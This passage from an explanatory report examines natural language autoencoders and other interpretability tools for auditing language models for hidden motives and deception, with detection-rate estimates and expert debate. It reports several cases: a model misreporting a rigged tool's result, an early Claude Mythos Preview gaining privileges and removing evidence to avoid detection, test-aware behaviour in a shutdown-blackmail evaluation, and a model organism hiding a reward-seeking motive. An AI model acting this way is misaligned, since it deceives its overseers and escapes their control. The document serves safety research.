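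Unlike a probe, an NLA can produce descriptions of subjects that nobody thought to look for, and this helped in the Opus 4.6 audit. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began, and even before the one obvious cue in the prompt, the word "vodka". When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They suspected that somebody had translated the questions in some training examples into English but not the answers, and they later found such examples.

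In another case, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool. A separate method, which traces how SAE features influence one another, supported this. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model misreported the tool's result. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive.

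Later audits have also used NLAs. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain privileges it should not have had and then removed the evidence. In the NLA's descriptions, the clean-up was an attempt to avoid detection.

### Did the model suspect a test?

Good behaviour in a safety test is weaker evidence of safety if the model suspects it is being tested. One of Anthropic's tests checks whether a model will resort to blackmail when it learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that the engineer is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about being tested. But an NLA description of its activations included the words "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

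To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the model as test-aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the rate as 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, where the model never said it suspected a test. The rate was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a common coding benchmark, and under 1% for real conversations on Claude.ai. It exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10, no transcript mentioned a test in words.

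Nobody can observe directly what the model believed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked whether the rate moved as expected when they changed the model's grounds for suspicion:

- *Tests and real use.* The rate was low in real use. Of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's coding tool, the method flagged two, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.
- *Changing the activations.* The researchers computed a direction from prompts that did and did not tell the model it was being tested. Adding this direction to the activations raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate.
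- *More realistic prompts.* They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound like ordinary requests. The rate fell or stayed the same on every one, though several of the differences were within the noise.

This is good evidence that the descriptions pick up something connected with testing, but weaker evidence that they reflect the model's belief that it is being tested. A tool that detected the topic of testing, whatever the model believed, could pass all three checks, and the two flagged coding conversations look like that kind of error. The researchers treat the rate as a way to compare evaluations, and a rate of 20% does not mean that the model thinks it is being tested 20% of the time.

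A toy experiment provides stronger evidence of a causal link. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, with a system prompt showing that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the NLA's description so that even numbers were penalised, converted the original and edited descriptions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. This produced odd answers more often than adding a random direction did. However, the original behaviour was brittle, and the researchers could not reproduce it reliably through Anthropic's public service.

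The blackmail test also offers rare evidence of what an NLA misses, because the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA detected that suspicion. Sampling is part of the reason. If a suspicion takes up 20 tokens of a 5,000-token answer, a random sample of 50 tokens has only about an 18% chance of including any of them. But the NLA's descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it either. An auditor who relied on the NLA alone would have found no sign of suspicion in some transcripts where the model had openly stated it.

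### False descriptions that work

NLA descriptions contain many false statements. One description of a couplet about a rabbit and a carrot quoted "Wearing my white jacket", a phrase that was not in the text. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), an outside test of the method, the text supported 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about themes, 28% of its claims about particular people or things, and 24% of its claims about details.

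Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that true claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, and that deleting true claims usually harmed the reconstruction more. They therefore look for recurring themes in the descriptions and confirm anything important by other means. However, they could test these patterns only on claims about the text, which a reader can check. An audit for deception depends on claims about what the model is thinking, and it is unclear whether the same patterns hold for those claims.

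Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training objective rewards identifying an activation rather than describing it correctly. A successful reconstruction shows that the description contains enough information to identify the activation, but the description may still be wrong. Similarly, "the guest drinking champagne" may lead a waiter to the right person even if the glass contains sparkling water.

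The outside test shows how poorly FVE can track accuracy. The researchers trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model. One started from Claude's sensible guesses and the other from guesses that Claude had deliberately made false. After reinforcement learning, they reached almost the same FVE, 0.70 and 0.68. But a Claude judge rated only 7.6% of the first NLA's claims as accurate, and 0.7% of the second's. This is another example of non-identifiability, because very different descriptions fit the same activations about equally well.

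This may be partly because most of an NLA's accuracy comes from the last paragraph of its descriptions, which quotes the final token. Claude usually quoted that token correctly even when asked to make everything up, and an NLA trained on last paragraphs alone reached an FVE of 0.67. The result may not hold for larger models, since even the better of the two NLAs was far less accurate than Anthropic's. In another test, reinforcement learning did remove useless content. The researchers added a call for the destruction of Carthage to every starting guess, and it disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps.

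Better training reduces the false claims. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trained descriptions to distinguish between whole ranges of possible activations instead of recovering a single one. This limited the growth of false claims in three families of models. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final training phase that rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones, as judged by a language model. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but using the same reward throughout training made them vague and full of hedges.

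Bazzani and Mossing also built tests with known answers, using the small model Qwen3-8B. In one test, the model had to identify the period in which a book was written, the native language of an essay's author, or the age group of a blogger. For almost every wording of the question, it answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of its activations than from the text. NLAs can therefore reveal information that is in a model's activations but missing from its answers.

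Results were worse on a test closer to auditing, which involved judging whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, that is, whether the model would have answered differently without it. After the first 100 training steps, neither more training nor a better design improved the results. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would do in other circumstances. They cite research in which NLAs and several similar tools were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. This is a serious limitation for detecting deception, because an auditor wants to know what the model would do if it thought nobody was watching.

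### Planted flaws and natural ones

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on a model organism, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, and to hide this motive. Reward models are the systems that grade answers during training. The hidden motive produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. An AI auditor succeeded if it discovered the motive.

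Without access to the training data, the auditor won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time with other tools. An NLA therefore clearly helps an auditor find evidence of a hidden motive, but finding nothing is only weak evidence that there isn't one. If an auditor had a 15% chance of finding a hidden motive and never reported one that wasn't there, an unsuccessful search would lower a 10% suspicion only to 8.6%. The result also depended on which layer the NLA read. NLAs that read a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned the motive, while those that read a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned only some of the habits. In a real audit, nobody would know in advance which layer to read.

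Detection rates have to be measured on organisms like this one, so their value depends on how closely the organisms resemble a model that became deceptive by itself. The way researchers plant the flaw is one reason to doubt the resemblance. The Haiku organism learned about reward models from invented documents. In earlier work, auditors succeeded with an SAE whose training data included those documents, but failed with one whose training data did not. A model that became deceptive in ordinary training might have no such documents in its training data. The NLA did not need the documents in its own training data, but it started as a copy of the organism, which had been trained on them.

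Training for commercial use also tends to remove visible dishonesty, so any deception that survives it may be harder to detect than a flaw researchers have recently planted in a test model. Researchers also tend to keep the test models whose lies they can confirm in some other way, as in both of the large probe studies.

The difference could also make deception easier to detect. A probe that misses a model organism's reflexive falsehoods might still catch a model that lies strategically, because such a model has to keep track of the truth.

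A developer who can't decide between these arguments should average the detection rates they imply. If rates of 90% and 30% seem equally likely, the average is 60%, and a clean reading lowers the chance of deception from 10% to about 4.5%. That remaining chance is almost four times what it would be if the detection rate were known to be 90%.

Audits of real models avoid the problem of planted flaws. The Russian answers and the Mythos Preview clean-up show that NLAs can find problems that nobody planted, but such audits don't show how many similar problems the auditors missed.

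### How reliable could interpretability become?

*The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the best-known case for optimism. Testing a model's behaviour cannot show whether it is deceptive, since a deceptive model would behave well when tested. Amodei compares this approach to finding out whether people are terrorists by asking them. Interpretability research had also progressed quickly. Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million features in a medium-sized commercial model, although Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts. Amodei would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years there will be an "MRI for AI", a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced AI. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

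The need has grown since then because written reasoning is becoming a weaker guide. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. But defenders of interpretability have become more careful in their claims. In its May 2026 summary, Anthropic says NLAs have "meaningfully advanced" its ability to audit models for hidden motivations, but calls the auditing game a toy model of misalignment and advises confirming findings independently. Even allowing for the hard conditions, an auditor that finds a planted motive in at most 15% of attempts is far from meeting the 2027 goal. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, FAR.AI finds it very difficult to see how developers could become highly confident that a model is aligned without effective lie detection, but concedes that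 the research "is not there yet".

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that anyone can explain a large model both briefly and accurately. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while people can work with perhaps a paragraph at a time. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, a much smaller model could presumably do the same job. Much of a model's size handles cases that no simple rule covers, so a readable explanation will leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They also note that researchers had high hopes for saliency maps, single neurons and SAEs and were disappointed each time, and that Google DeepMind lowered the priority of its SAE work in March 2025.

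The argument about size is strongest against attempts to explain everything a model does. To rule out deception, an auditor needs to establish only one fact. A short statement such as "This company paid no bribes" can be true of a huge company, though an accountant might have to examine every payment to confirm it. The argument about unusual cases is harder to answer, because a deceptive model might lie only on the rare occasions when lying would achieve something important.

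Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer studying patterns of activity across many neurons to tracing circuits. NLAs arguably fit that approach better than they fit circuit tracing, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the verbaliser as a black box rather than a mechanistic method. The audits are therefore evidence against the claim that interpretability has brought almost no returns, but they do little to support the mechanistic approach. Researchers still need a detection rate, whichever approach they use.

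Neel Nanda used to think interpretability could realistically lead to highly reliable safeguards, but in 2025 he argued that it will not reliably find deceptive AI. The tools miss things, and researchers can't tell how much because they don't know what is really happening inside a model. Models also seem to contain a long tail of odd rules and special cases, and nobody can say whether an auditor would have to understand 90% of a model or 99.99% of it before concluding that it isn't deceptive. Nanda allows that huge numbers of AI researchers might change this, and he is more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned.

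Nanda is just as pessimistic about behavioural tests, and so recommends using them together with interpretability. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda called for a portfolio of methods and described probes as a simple, boring technique that works. By the end of 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to work it could test on current ones (Nanda, 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*).

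A portfolio of tests can help if the tests make different mistakes. Suppose 10% of models are deceptive, and four tests each catch 30% of deceptive models and flag 5% of honest ones. If their mistakes are independent, a deceptive model passes all four tests 24% of the time, and passing all four lowers the chance that a model is deceptive from 10% to 3.2%. However, 19% of honest models would fail at least one test. If all four tests miss the same deceptive models, using four catches no more of them than using one.

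Amodei and Nanda agree that developers should look inside models, but they disagree about how high the detection rate can go. On present evidence, Nanda's position is safer to plan around because it does not depend on a breakthrough. A developer who followed it would still benefit if Amodei turned out to be right.

### Stating what an audit covered

Auditors can at least report what a finding of no deception is based on. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical team that examines 30% of a model's computations and announces that it found no deception circuit. The circuit could be in the other 70%. If it is equally likely to be anywhere in the computations, and the team would always recognise it when examining it, the detection rate is 30%, the same as for the weaker detector in the table above. If the team would recognise it only nine times out of ten, the rate falls to 27%.

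Nobody knows how to measure the share of a model's computations that an audit has covered, and Barez and colleagues assume a figure for the example. Auditors also don't search at random. A team might examine the 1,000 SAE features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour and find that none of them contributes to deception. The team may still have missed features that do contribute but have harmless-sounding descriptions.

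Barez and colleagues recommend that auditors state which behaviours, features or computations they examined, which tools they used, and what those tools' limits are. For example, a team should write that it found no deception circuit among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores, rather than that no such circuit exists. An equivalent statement for an NLA would give the layer, the number of tokens sampled from each transcript and the kinds of transcript. It would be even more useful if it included how often the same procedure found a hidden motive in a model known to have one.

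The statement should also name the model that the auditors examined. Many circuit studies analyse a simpler stand-in, built from SAE-like parts to imitate the original network. Since networks with the same outputs can differ internally, a deception mechanism could be present in the original but missing from the stand-in. Barez and colleagues conclude that such a study can show only that researchers did not find the mechanism in the stand-in, and they consider this far from a useful guarantee when safety is at stake.
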